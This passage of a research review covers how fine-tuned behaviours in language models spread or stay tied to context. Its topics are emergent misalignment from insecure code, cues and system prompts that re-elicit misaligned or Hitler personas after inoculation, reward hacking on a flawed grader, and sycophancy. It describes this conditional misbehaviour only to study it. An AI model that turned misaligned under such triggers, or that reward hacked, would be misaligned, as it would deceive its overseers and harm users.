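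Cues made a much larger difference when the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 90% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25.0% of the time when a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string. The same prompt raised GPT-4.1's rate from at most 2.1% to 43.3%. With only 20% insecure code, the rates under the Python prompt were still 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Wang and colleagues found that bad code caused misalignment only when it made up three quarters of the data, but a coding cue might have lowered that threshold considerably.

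Later training on good data weakened the conditional behaviour much more. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, a GPT-4o model earlier trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the Python prompt, still about ten times its rate without the prompt.

The cue can also be broader than an exact string of words. Murray and colleagues took prompts that had exposed faults in several commercial models and in Tülu 3, reworded each in 20 ways, and sampled 100 replies to every version. Failure rates fell only slightly. The test of new wording described earlier would therefore make most of these faults look more general than a memorised phrase, although they still depend on some feature of the request.

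### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also make a behaviour depend on a prompt on purpose. In inoculation prompting, they add a prompt asking for an unwanted trait to the training examples, then use the model without that prompt. The trait should then appear less often than after ordinary fine-tuning on the same responses. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in separate papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

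Tan and colleagues' simplest example uses answers to school mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches GPT-4.1 both traits. When every training example begins with "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answers other questions in English, though often in capitals.

They explain this by how surprising the trait is during training. If the added prompt already makes Spanish likely, the Spanish words contribute little to the loss, so training does little to change the model's general choice of language. Two findings fit this explanation. Wichers and colleagues report that a prompt inoculates better if it elicits the unwanted behaviour more strongly before fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt describing insecure code reduced emergent misalignment, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention the errors did not.

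Training on insecure code with the general-purpose inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated broad misalignment when the model was tested without the prompt. The model still wrote insecure code in those tests. One training run can therefore produce a narrow behaviour that appears by default and a broad one that appears only with a cue.

Harmless-sounding prompts can bring the broad behaviour back. In GPT-4.1 models with this inoculation, Dubiński and colleagues elicited misaligned answers with the system prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." The same prompt had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code. In another experiment, they inoculated models against the Hitler persona with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Most of these models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler without a system prompt,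 but did so nearly every time with the inoculation prompt. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back. The results varied greatly between seeds. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!" some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. With a different inoculation prompt, only close variants of it brought the persona back.

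*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports something similar for an invented token meant to confine bad behaviour. Negating the sentence that contained the token often failed to prevent the behaviour, which suggests that the token mattered more than the sentence's meaning. But English synonyms for the token often triggered the behaviour too, so the model had not tied it to one exact string.

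The model's internal activity may predict misaligned answers better than the wording of the prompt does. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five kinds of bad advice, using the "malicious, evil assistant" inoculation prompt. The smaller models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt. For many other system prompts, they measured how closely the model's activity just before it answered resembled its average activity on the training examples. The rank correlation between this similarity and the rate of misaligned answers was 0.89 in the smaller models and 0.77 in the larger ones. For similarity in the text of the prompts, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.51.

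The gap was wider when the inoculated trait was writing in capitals. Internal similarity gave correlations of 0.90 and 0.92, while textual similarity gave −0.24 and −0.19, presumably because an instruction never to use capitals is worded much like an instruction always to use them. Kwon and colleagues point out that these results are only correlational. Some of their test prompts also explicitly ask for bad advice, which could raise both the similarity and the misbehaviour.

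### Irrelevant prompts and rephrased prompts

If inoculation worked only by making a trait less surprising, adding an irrelevant fact to the training prompts should have no effect. Riché and Warncke tested this in seven set-ups based on the two inoculation papers, each with one trait to keep and one to suppress. They compared a fixed inoculation prompt, many rephrasings of it (thousands where the dataset was large enough), and fixed irrelevant prompts such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." The table gives their own ratings of the evidence for three effects.

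| Set-up | Irrelevant prompts suppress some traits | Inoculation also suppresses the wanted trait | Rephrasing restores some of the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | No | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Reward hacking | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
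| Persuasive forum replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |
| Short coding problems | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

Rephrasing the inoculation prompt worked best when French was the wanted trait and capitals the unwanted one. A single prompt suppressed nearly all the French as well as the capitals. Using many rephrasings restored the French while still suppressing the capitals.

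In most other set-ups, the unwanted trait came back too. Rephrasing increased both Spanish and capitals, whichever was unwanted. It eliminated the reduction in emergent misalignment for insecure code and most of that reduction for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task). After training on bad medical advice, the models recovered most of the narrow behaviour but were only slightly less misaligned than without inoculation.

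When the wording varies, the model has no single fixed phrase to depend on, which would explain why the wanted trait spreads again. Varied wording may also make the model slower to connect the unwanted trait with the request for it, which would weaken the inoculation. Riché and Warncke could not determine how much each process contributes. Varied prompts may work better when the examples that carry them also show the wanted trait on its own. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues did this with 5% of the data in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), and they retained more of the wanted trait while suppressing the unwanted one further.

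Some inoculations appear to succeed because the model hardly learns anything in training. This happens when the added prompt asks for exactly what the responses contain, such as harmful medical advice, so the loss is low from the start. Riché and Warncke count several of their own inoculation prompts among these cases.

They also found that changing the system prompt between training and testing affects results even without inoculation. Models trained on insecure code under Qwen's default system prompt were clearly less misaligned when tested with "You are a helpful assistant" than models trained and tested with the same prompt, although both prompts are neutral. A measured rate of emergent misalignment can therefore partly reflect whether the researchers happened to test with the training prompt.

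The evidence is limited because each data point comes from one seed, the models are weaker than those in the original papers, and the two traits are often related. In the Spanish set-up, irrelevant prompts made the traits spread more. Tan and colleagues saw no effect from irrelevant prompts in GPT-4.1, and *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that prompts asking for the trait reduced emergent misalignment more than placebo prompts did, in the strongest case from around 7% to 0.2–0.3%. Riché and Warncke themselves believe that inoculation, when it works well, mostly acts on the unwanted trait. Conditionalization probably explains part of the published effects, and more in some set-ups than in others.

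### The Persona Hierarchy Model

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for why one fixed prompt confines a behaviour while another lets it spread. It suggests that a language model has a default persona, the helpful assistant that appears without a system prompt, which influences behaviour in every context. Other system prompts evoke local personas that remain partly under its influence. On this account, a behaviour spreads when the training prompt evokes a persona close to the default, because fine-tuning then changes the shared part, whereas with a more distant persona it changes mostly the local part.

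The motivating example is a Qwen3-4B model fine-tuned, without a system prompt, to accept harmful requests. It accepted all of them. A system prompt telling it to refuse reduced the acceptance rate to 26.2%, compared with 0% for the original model, so the instruction only partly overrode the new default.

The main experiment covered four behaviours: mentioning goblins (borrowed from an episode at OpenAI), keeping mathematical reasoning short, confirming a user's answer with praise, and reward hacking on programming tasks. Each behaviour was trained separately under each of 15 system prompts in two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, which makes 120 fine-tuned models. The prompts ranged from "You are a helpful assistant" to ones about an amnesiac, a cyborg and an alchemist's artificial being.

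They score each model's narrowness as

$$\text{narrowness} = B(s_{\text{train}}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}B(s_i)$$

where B is the rate of the behaviour under a given system prompt, s_train is the training prompt, and s₁ to sₙ are the other test prompts, excluding any that request the behaviour. (For short reasoning, they use the percentage reduction in length instead.) Suppose the invented model admits 95% of its errors under the Python-reviewer prompt, 50% with no system prompt, 40% as a "helpful assistant" and 30% as a travel agent. The mean of the last three is 40%, so the narrowness is 55 points. If it admitted 90% in all three other contexts, the narrowness would be 5. But a model that had learned nothing and admitted 30% everywhere would score 0, so a low score indicates broad learning only if the behaviour is also common under the training prompt.

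Before any fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each training prompt was from the default. They ran the original model on 10,000 web texts under each prompt, averaged its internal activity at the last input token, and computed the cosine distance between that average and the one for the default prompt. The greater the distance, the narrower the behaviour turned out to be. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, averaged 0.72 over the four behaviours for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. (The paper's abstract calls this a correlation with similarity, but its method and results concern distance.)

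The distance is measured in the model before fine-tuning, so the training cannot have caused it, and a developer could use it to compare candidate prompts in advance. However, it accounts for only roughly half of the variation in narrowness for Qwen and a third for Llama, and Zhao and colleagues offer it only as a guide to which contexts will be relatively narrow. The correlation also does not show that a shared persona is responsible. Prompts far from the default are also more unusual, and a model may pick up an unusual prompt more easily as a cue.

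#### Patching the model's internal activity

Activation patching tests which parts of a computation a behaviour depends on. Zhao and colleagues gave the fine-tuned and original models the same input, then replaced the fine-tuned model's activity at one layer with the original's. They did this either at the tokens of the system prompt or at the tokens that introduce the assistant's reply, which are the same in every context. If the behaviour becomes rarer, the replaced activity was contributing to it.

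Patching the system prompt had more effect than patching the start of the reply in models with narrow behaviour, and less effect in models with broad behaviour. In a model trained to reward hack as a "helpful assistant", patching the start of the reply at layer 16 cut the hacking rate from 72% to 46%.

A narrow behaviour must depend on the system prompt in some way, but that alone doesn't guarantee this result, because the patch leaves the prompt in place and removes only what fine-tuning changed in the model's processing of it up to that layer. The result therefore suggests that narrow training changes how the model represents the prompt itself, and that broad training changes something that all contexts share. Patching shows that these activations contribute to the behaviour in these models, but it cannot show that they amount to a persona. The link between patching effects and narrowness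 is again a correlation across models.

#### Two stages of training

A stronger test is to change the distance between the training prompt and the default prompt and see whether the narrowness changes. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on one behaviour with no system prompt, then on a second behaviour under another prompt. After the model was first trained to mention goblins, the narrowness of later sycophancy training fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points, and the later prompts had moved closer to the default.

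The drop was largest when both stages trained the same behaviour, from 51.0 to 5.8 for reward hacking. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first stage alone had produced reward hacking in 64.5% of answers in other contexts, and the second stage raised this only to 71.0%.

In a more direct test, the researchers trained the model to respond to 8,000 web texts under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no system prompt. This reduced the distance between the two conditions by 94%. When they then trained behaviours under the mentor prompt, narrowness fell from 18.5 to −0.1 for reward hacking and from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. So something besides distance must have kept the goblin behaviour tied to the mentor prompt.

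They also aligned two prompts unrelated to the mentor. This barely changed the mentor prompt's distance from the default, yet narrowness fell by 9 points for sycophancy and rose by 7.5 for reward hacking. Changes of that size may therefore be noise or a general effect of extra training, but the largest drops are well outside that range. Those drops support the claim that similarity to the default broadens later learning, but they would also be expected if the model had simply learned to ignore the mentor prompt and so could no longer use it as a cue.

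#### A penalty that confines the behaviour

Zhao and colleagues also used the idea to stop a behaviour from spreading. Their method, persona-preserving regularization, adds a second term to the loss:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{task loss under the training prompt} + \text{KL divergence under the default prompt}$$

The divergence is measured from the original model, as in Soligo and colleagues' attempt to confine bad medical advice. Here the penalty covers one context, and the question is whether it also protects other contexts.

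| Behaviour and training prompt | Model | Penalty | Rate under training prompt (%) | Mean rate under other prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins, "helpful assistant" | Qwen3-4B | No | 56.0 | 39.4 |
| | | Yes | 61.0 | 4.5 |
| Reward hacking, "helpful assistant" | Llama-3.1-8B | No | 87.9 | 87.1 |
| | | Yes | 86.7 | 24.5 |
| Risky financial advice, a session number | Llama-3.1-8B | No | 57.1 | 48.8 |
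| | | Yes | 68.8 | 3.3 |

The last pair of rows shows most clearly how context-bound behaviour differs from recall. Every training conversation was about finance and began with the same arbitrary session number. The rates are for misaligned answers to general questions outside finance. With the penalty, the number triggered misaligned answers across unrelated topics, and the model gave almost none without it. Without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers almost as often when the number was missing, so a prompt repeated throughout training does not automatically become a strict condition for the behaviour.

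In reinforcement learning, the penalty kept the model from learning to reward hack, rather than confining the hacking to one context. Qwen3-4B was trained on programming problems with a grader that accepted any answer containing its own empty test function. After ordinary training, the model exploited this flaw in 42–55% of answers, even under a system prompt that forbade it. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% under all four test prompts, including the one used in training, perhaps because the model rarely tried the exploit and so was seldom rewarded for it. Accuracy under the training prompt rose from 38.0% to 44.2% with the penalty and to 45.4% with ordinary training, though the variation between runs was nearly as large as these gains.

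All of these contexts are system prompts. No one yet knows whether distance from the default also matters when a long conversation, a document or a user's framing sets the context.

### Small models that learned only the style

A model can also carry the style of a trained behaviour over to new tasks without the substance the developer wanted. Sadasivan (2026), in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, tried to train small models to check their own work, admit uncertainty and use feedback. Larger models wrote the training examples in four stages, which added warmth, rigour, self-criticism and a final synthesis.

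Training a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters on 1,085 examples did not improve its scores on a standard coding test or on a measure of awareness of its own limits. Sadasivan first measured gains of 15.3 points on the coding test and 33.9 on the other measure, but rechecked both before publishing and found errors in how they were measured. The coding test had cut answers off at 512 tokens. With a limit of 1,024, the original model scored 36.0% and the trained one 28.0%. On the other measure, the judge's instructions had led it to reward the trained model's hedging phrases whether or not they were appropriate. Under equal conditions, the trained model scored 12.07 out of 25 and the original 12.39.

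In a further test, the model was told that its first answer was wrong. The trained model wrote phrases such as "let me reconsider" but corrected its answer only 7.5% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the original model. It used these phrases on new problems, so it had generalised the wording but not the ability to correct an error.

The same kind of training damaged larger models too. On questions about French cooking, Gemma 4 E2B covered 37.9% of the required facts after training, down from 45.2%, although the training answers contained the correct facts. Sadasivan suggests that the examples' uniform style was easier to learn than their varied content, but notes that the evidence does not isolate the mechanism.

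He then tried two methods that leave the weights unchanged. Scaling down the attention heads that seemed related to a disposition failed in all five variants, and the one apparent success did not recur with a new seed. The other method applied a small classifier to the model's final internal state to determine when an answer needed a hedge. In cross-validation, the classifier scored 0.683 at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (chance is 0.5), but it scored only 0.516 on fresh prompts.

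These failures cover five models with at most 2.3 billion parameters, mostly on questions that need a judge, so they do not show that larger models would fail in the same way. GPT-4.1 did learn a usable form of honesty from the 770 short exchanges of Li, Phuong and Tan, in which each admission matched a checkable fact about the answer before it. Sadasivan's examples did not link self-critical phrases to actual errors as directly, so the difference may be due to the data as much as to model size.

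## Measurements of how far a learned behaviour carries over

A fine-tuned model that rarely shows the trained behaviour on new topics may have learned it narrowly or hardly learned it at all. Suppose the developer in the invented example halves the number of training steps, and the model then admits fewer errors about history and budgets. Shorter training may have made the behaviour narrower, but it may instead have weakened the behaviour overall, in which case the model would also admit fewer errors about Python. To tell these apart, researchers train many versions of a model and compare their out-of-domain rates with their in-domain rates.

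### A straight line between two topics

The method comes mainly from work on image classifiers. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on two sets of images, one like the training images and one from a different source. For many pairs of image sets, the models fell close to a single straight line when one accuracy was plotted against the other, both after a probit transform.

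The probit of a rate p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the point that has a share p of the area under a standard normal curve to its left. A rate of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% a probit of about 1, and 16% a probit of about −1. The transform stretches the ends of the scale, so the step from 97.7% to 99.9% is as long as the step from 50% to 86%. Raw percentages stop at 0 and 100, so a straight-line trend would bend or be cut off near those limits.

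Miller and colleagues also give a simple case in which the line follows from the mathematics. Two classes of points lie around the centres μ and −μ with spread σ, and a linear classifier with weights w separates them. The probit of its accuracy is then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert}$$

Suppose the centres in the new data are a times as far out, the spread is c times as large, and the centres have also shifted in a random direction. With many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to w, so the shift barely affects the result. The new probit is therefore about a/c times the old one for every such classifier, however it was trained. The argument fails if w depends on the direction of the shift, as it might if the pretraining data contain information about the shift. All the language models discussed here are pretrained, so for them the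 line is an empirical finding that needs its own evidence.

Mukherjee and colleagues looked for the same relationship in trained behaviour. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: two Qwen models, a Llama, an OLMo and Falcon Mamba, which isn't a transformer. One set of runs taught unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and the tests added cooking, cybersecurity, home repair (DIY) and social advice. The other set taught sycophancy, meaning uncritical agreement with the user, on legal or medical questions, and the tests added finance, security and sport. For each pair of topics they fitted

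$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

where p_in and p_out are the elicitation rates in and out of domain, α is the intercept and β the slope. The table shows what two slopes from their medicine-to-DIY experiments would imply with an invented intercept of −1.

| In-domain rate | Probit | Out-of-domain rate, slope 0.63 | Out-of-domain rate, slope 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
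| 16% | −1 | 5% | 9% |
| 50% | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 84% | 1 | 36% | 26% |
| 97.7% | 2 | 60% | 40% |

At 84%, for instance, the probit is about 1, so the slope of 0.63 gives −1 + 0.63 × 1 = −0.37, which corresponds to a rate of about 36%. The slope of 0.37 gives −0.63, or about 26%. Below 50% the order reverses, and the smaller slope implies slightly more carry-over. The slope alone therefore does not determine which model generalises more at a given level of learning.

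When training could change every layer, the points from all five models lay close to one line for each pair of topics. For medicine and DIY, the line accounted for 97% of the variation. On 547,156 replies, the study's own rubric classified 25.4% as unsafe, while the rubric from the original work on emergent misalignment classified only 4.3%. The relationship stayed roughly linear despite the change of judge, with slopes between about 0.56 and 0.70.

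### Settings that move a model along the line

Learning rate, weight decay, training length, batch size, number of examples and LoRA rank all changed how strongly the models learned the behaviour, but mostly had little effect on how far it spread at a given strength. On this evidence, a developer who lowers the learning rate to stop unsafe medical advice from spreading to DIY will usually get a model that gives unsafe medical advice less often too.

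The lines do not coincide exactly. For the larger Qwen model, the slope for a given pair of topics differed by up to 0.13 between weight-decay settings. With the invented intercept, lowering the slope from 0.63 to 0.50 would reduce the out-of-domain rate from 36% to 31% at an in-domain rate of 84%. Some of the high R² also comes from the wide range of learning rates, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻². Some models had learned almost nothing and others had learned the behaviour thoroughly, and across a range that wide, even a loose relationship can account for most of the variation. Only the learning-rate sweep covered all five models, and most of the other sweeps used the larger Qwen alone.

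Miller and colleagues saw similar stability in image classifiers when they varied the model size, regularization, optimization settings and training time. But weight decay did seem to change the relationship when they fine-tuned pretrained models to recognise animals in wildlife photographs. There was no clear line for images of tissue from different hospitals, where models with 95% accuracy in domain ranged from about 50% to 95% on images from a new hospital. The stability therefore depends on the data and models, and needs to be checked in each new case.

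### Training only some of the layers

The choice of layers to train did change the slope. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the experiments while training only three consecutive layers, at different depths. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers gave a smaller slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of topics, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. From medicine to DIY, the slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three.

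Training only early layers sometimes produced a steeper slope than training the whole model. In OLMo, the slope from medicine to sport was 1.15 when training only the first three layers, 0.82 when training all layers and 0.69 when training only the last three. Freezing most of a model therefore does not by itself make the behaviour narrow.

Because a smaller slope can come with a higher intercept, the researchers also compared the rates of unsafe answers directly. They paired runs that trained the first three layers with runs that trained the last three, keeping the model, the data and most settings the same, and required the in-domain rates to differ by at most two percentage points. Across 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers instead of the first lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of 1.95 points. In the 376 comparisons where both models gave unsafe answers at least half the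 time in domain, the median reduction was 28.2 points, and the last-layer model had the lower rate in 94.4% of them. A gap that grows with learning is to be expected, since both kinds of run start from the same original model. The comparisons overlap, though, because each pair of runs counts once for every test topic. Also, 1,112 of the 1,450 comparisons come from one Qwen model.

The reason for the effect of depth is unknown. One guess is that early or middle layers hold the features that make unsafe behaviour general. To test this, the researchers added a vector for unsafe behaviour to the model's internal activity without changing the weights. The vector produced the behaviour most easily at middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth, so the layers where a vector works best do not predict where training will make the behaviour spread. The judge probably did not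 cause the effect of depth, because the effect also appeared when the researchers trained the larger Qwen model to answer reading-comprehension questions and scored the answers against reference texts.

#### The sycophancy exception

For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference. Whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained, the rates on new topics roughly equalled the rate on the training topic. They suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily than unsafe advice, so that new topics are effectively in domain.

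Another possible explanation is that the model learned to respond to the wording of the prompts. Both training prompts that the paper prints as examples of sycophancy open with the user's name, followed by a mistaken belief that starts with "I believe that". If the test prompts on finance and sport have the same form, a model that had only learned to agree with whatever follows "I believe that" would show equal rates of sycophancy on every topic. Rewording the test prompts would distinguish this from a general disposition to agree. All these slopes measure carry-over between topics, and they provide little evidence about carry-over to new wording, long conversations or different system prompts.

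### Predictions for models left out of the fit

The line would be most useful if a developer could fit it on some models and apply it to another. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the line to the other four, and predicting the missing model's out-of-domain rates from its in-domain rates. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. R² was negative in 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, so those predictions were worse than using the left-out model's own average. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both behaviours.

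A good overall fit can mislead, as it does for OLMo. Its slope from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models. Predictions of its unsafe cooking advice after sports training had an R² of −6.81, partly because the true rates hardly varied, and an error of 14.3 points. An error of 10 points is tolerable for deciding whether a behaviour will spread widely or barely at all, but too large for certifying that a model will give unsafe advice less than 1% of the time.

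### Training loss and learning-rate schedules

Zhang and colleagues measured how much a model had learned by its loss on the training data instead of by an elicitation rate. They trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-4 on insecure code and several kinds of advice. In most cases, misalignment rose logarithmically as the loss fell, so each halving of the loss added roughly the same amount of misalignment. Even training on the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions caused some misalignment, though less than training on the most downvoted answers to the same questions. Part of the rise may therefore occur with any narrow fine-tuning.

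The unsuccessful search for a narrower solution used one Qwen model, fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The learning-rate schedules included cosine decay, cosine decay with restarts, and schedules that raised and lowered the rate in cycles. Large steps late in training might move the weights from one solution to another.

The runs were compared in pairs where one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The largest gap in score was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on the usual 24 test questions, about 4 points on 200 general questions, and about 2 or less on 320 questions from a harmfulness benchmark. The gap on the 24 questions was mostly noise rather than evidence of a narrower solution, because the largest of many noisy differences is bound to look large when there are few questions.

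This is good evidence that these schedules did not help, but weaker evidence that no training procedure would. The cyclic schedules with the same learning rate had nearly identical loss curves, and the cosine ones eventually converged, so the runs may all have reached much the same solution. The experiments also used only LoRA.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, conclude that models learn the task first and become misaligned through overtraining, which seems to contradict both studies. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and saved copies during training. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the last copy without statistically significant misalignment already had, on average, 93% of the final skill at writing insecure code. One DeepSeek model reached that point after 8 of 40 steps. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default removed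 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

A task score close to its ceiling can produce the same pattern even if both rates follow one line. On a hypothetical line in probits with slope 1 and intercept −4, an in-domain rate of 97.7% implies an out-of-domain rate of 2%, and 99.9% implies 18%. In percentages, the model has learned almost all of the task before the misalignment appears, but at 97.7% it is only about two thirds of the way from 50% to 99.9% in probits. Training loss doesn't have this ceiling, because it can keep falling after every sampled answer shows the behaviour.

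The medical runs fit this explanation but do not prove it. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, on average at 38.6% of task progress, and stopping early could not prevent this while keeping 90% of task progress. Schreiber and Goldstein offer a different explanation, that many of the test questions concern harm and safety and so are closer to medical advice than to code. They also found that task progress on code hardly correlated with the alignment score but correlated with the score on a truthfulness test at 0.62 on average. A saturated task score could weaken the first correlation, but it cannot easily explain why the second was so much stronger. The order in which behaviours change may well depend on how close they are to the task.

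### Distance from the training topic

Carry-over also varies with the distance between the training data and the test, so a single slope cannot fully describe it. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The political shift was smaller on questions about general worldview than on directly political ones, but it still affected a separate test of gender bias. When the training data were synthetic documents about factory farming, gig work or medical overdiagnosis, the models changed only their answers to directly related questions. Models therefore seem to generalise more readily from preferences stated in conversation than from facts in documents, at least for these subjects.

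A measure of how far a behaviour carries over has to account for more than the difference in subject. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 sober answers about economics, written from either a right-leaning or a left-leaning position. The models shifted in the matching direction on most other topics, including some everyday ones such as holiday planning. The shifts were largest on ideological topics such as criminal justice. Criminal justice has little to do with economics as a subject, but people's views on the two tend to be related.

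Graham and colleagues measure carry-over in two ways. Breadth is the range of topics on which the fine-tuned model's average position differs significantly from the original's. Amplification is how much further fine-tuning moves the model's answers than placing five of the training examples in its prompt does. The examples in the prompt moved answers in the same direction, but less far.

On leading questions designed to draw out extreme right-wing views, the model trained on right-leaning economics scored 0.28 for extremity, up from 0.09 for the original model. On the equivalent left-wing questions it scored 0.31, up from 0.11. A consistent right-wing persona should not produce more extreme left-wing answers, so some of the training's effect was probably a greater tendency to follow leading questions in either political direction. If only right-wing answers had been measured, that tendency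 would have been counted as ideology.

### A test for optimizers

Mukherjee and colleagues used AdamW, an optimizer that scales the step separately for each weight, in every run, so their results don't show whether another optimizer would give the same line. Changing AdamW's learning rate mainly changes how far the weights move at each step, whereas changing the optimizer also changes the direction they move in. The direction can matter because, as the experiments on layers show, the weights that fit the data do not all lie on one line.

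Those experiments also suggest one way an optimizer might matter. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so layers with large gradients change most. AdamW evens out these differences. An optimizer that concentrated the changes in later layers might have the same effect as freezing the early ones. This is conjecture, but a researcher could check it by recording how much each layer's weights change under each optimizer.

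An optimizer may only move a model along the line, or it may put the model on a different one. Suppose the invented developer trains one model with AdamW and another with SGD, for the same number of steps. The AdamW model admits 97% of its errors about Python and 66% of its errors on new topics, while the SGD model admits 80% and 40%. Both models lie on the same line, with intercept −0.8 and slope 0.65, so the SGD model has learned less, and the gap on new topics doesn't show that AdamW taught a more general disposition. On that line, an SGD model that admitted 97% of its Python errors would also admit 66% on new topics. If the developer trained the SGD model for longer and it reached 97% on Python but only 45% on new topics, the optimizer would have changed how the behaviour generalises.

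A fair comparison of optimizers therefore has to match in-domain learning. Using the same number of steps or the same learning rate won't achieve this, since the same learning rate produces very different changes to the weights under different optimizers. The developer can do this by sweeping the learning rate and training length for each optimizer until both cover a similar range of in-domain rates, then comparing out-of-domain rates where the in-domain rates match. Fitting a line to each optimizer's runs uses all the data, but the direct comparison matters more because the lines can differ in intercept as well as slope, and the true relationship may not be linear.

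Three practical problems can spoil the match.

- **Ceilings:** Rates of 95% and 97% look close, but with an intercept of −1 and a slope of 0.63 they imply 51% and 57% out of domain. In-domain rates between about 20% and 90% are safer, and matching the training loss as well gives a useful check.
- **Sampling noise:** With 256 prompts per topic and one reply to each, the difference between 36% and 26% has a margin of error of about eight points. With 85 prompts, the size of Mukherjee and colleagues' set on social advice, the margin is about 14 points.
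- **Seeds:** The gap between optimizers has to exceed the gap between runs that differ only in their random seed.

In *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) trained over 20,000 image and text classifiers with five optimizers. They grouped the models by in-domain accuracy and compared the average out-of-domain accuracy within each group. Among models with high in-domain accuracy, SGD with momentum (which adds a running average of past gradients) did better out of domain than Adam on 11 of 12 tasks. The gap was large on a toxic-comment detection task, where the best out-of-domain score was 57.7% with momentum and 46.8% with Adam, though in-domain accuracy was similar.

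The clearest exception was a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label in training and the opposite label in the test. The best Adam model scored 73.9% and the best momentum model 34.2%. The momentum models had learned the colour rule, while the Adam models had overfitted the individual training images, which happened to do less harm once the colours reversed. An optimizer can therefore do better out of domain because of the patterns in a particular dataset, without generally finding better solutions.

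These results seem to conflict with those of Miller and colleagues, who found that changing the optimization settings left image classifiers on the same line. The two studies used different datasets, and Naganuma and colleagues found that the relationship was straight on some datasets and curved on others. Naganuma and colleagues also kept Adam's ε setting small enough that Adam scaled each weight's step separately. With a large enough ε, Adam can behave much like SGD with momentum, so a comparison that allowed large values could find no difference between the two. Both studies measured accuracy on tasks with one right answer. For a behaviour such as admitting errors, the original language model already has tendencies, and the optimizer's effect may be larger, smaller or in the other direction.

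## Comparisons that vary the diversity of the training data

Most studies of carry-over keep the training examples fixed and change the settings. Others make the examples more or less varied. Much of this work grew out of a dispute about whether SFT can teach anything general, or whether that takes reinforcement learning (RL).

### The claim that supervised fine-tuning memorises

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and tested it with changed rules. In a card game, the model has to combine the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included this new rule. In a navigation task, the model learned to answer with compass directions such as "northeast", then had to use relative directions such as "slightly left"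 in the test. Each task had a text version and an image version.

| Test with the new rule | Before (%) | After RL (%) | After SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The navigation scores are the percentage of individual steps the model got right. On the text version, accuracy fell from 80.8% before SFT to 1.3% after it, so training removed an ability the model already had rather than just failing to add one. Choosing at random among the few permitted answers would probably score higher. Most likely the model knew where to go but was still answering in compass directions.

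On the card game, RL improves on the starting model by only three or four points. The RL runs also began from a model that had already had some SFT, so the comparison is not between RL alone and SFT alone. Chu and colleagues found that this initial SFT was needed to stabilise the answer format.

### What a fixed instruction lets the model ignore

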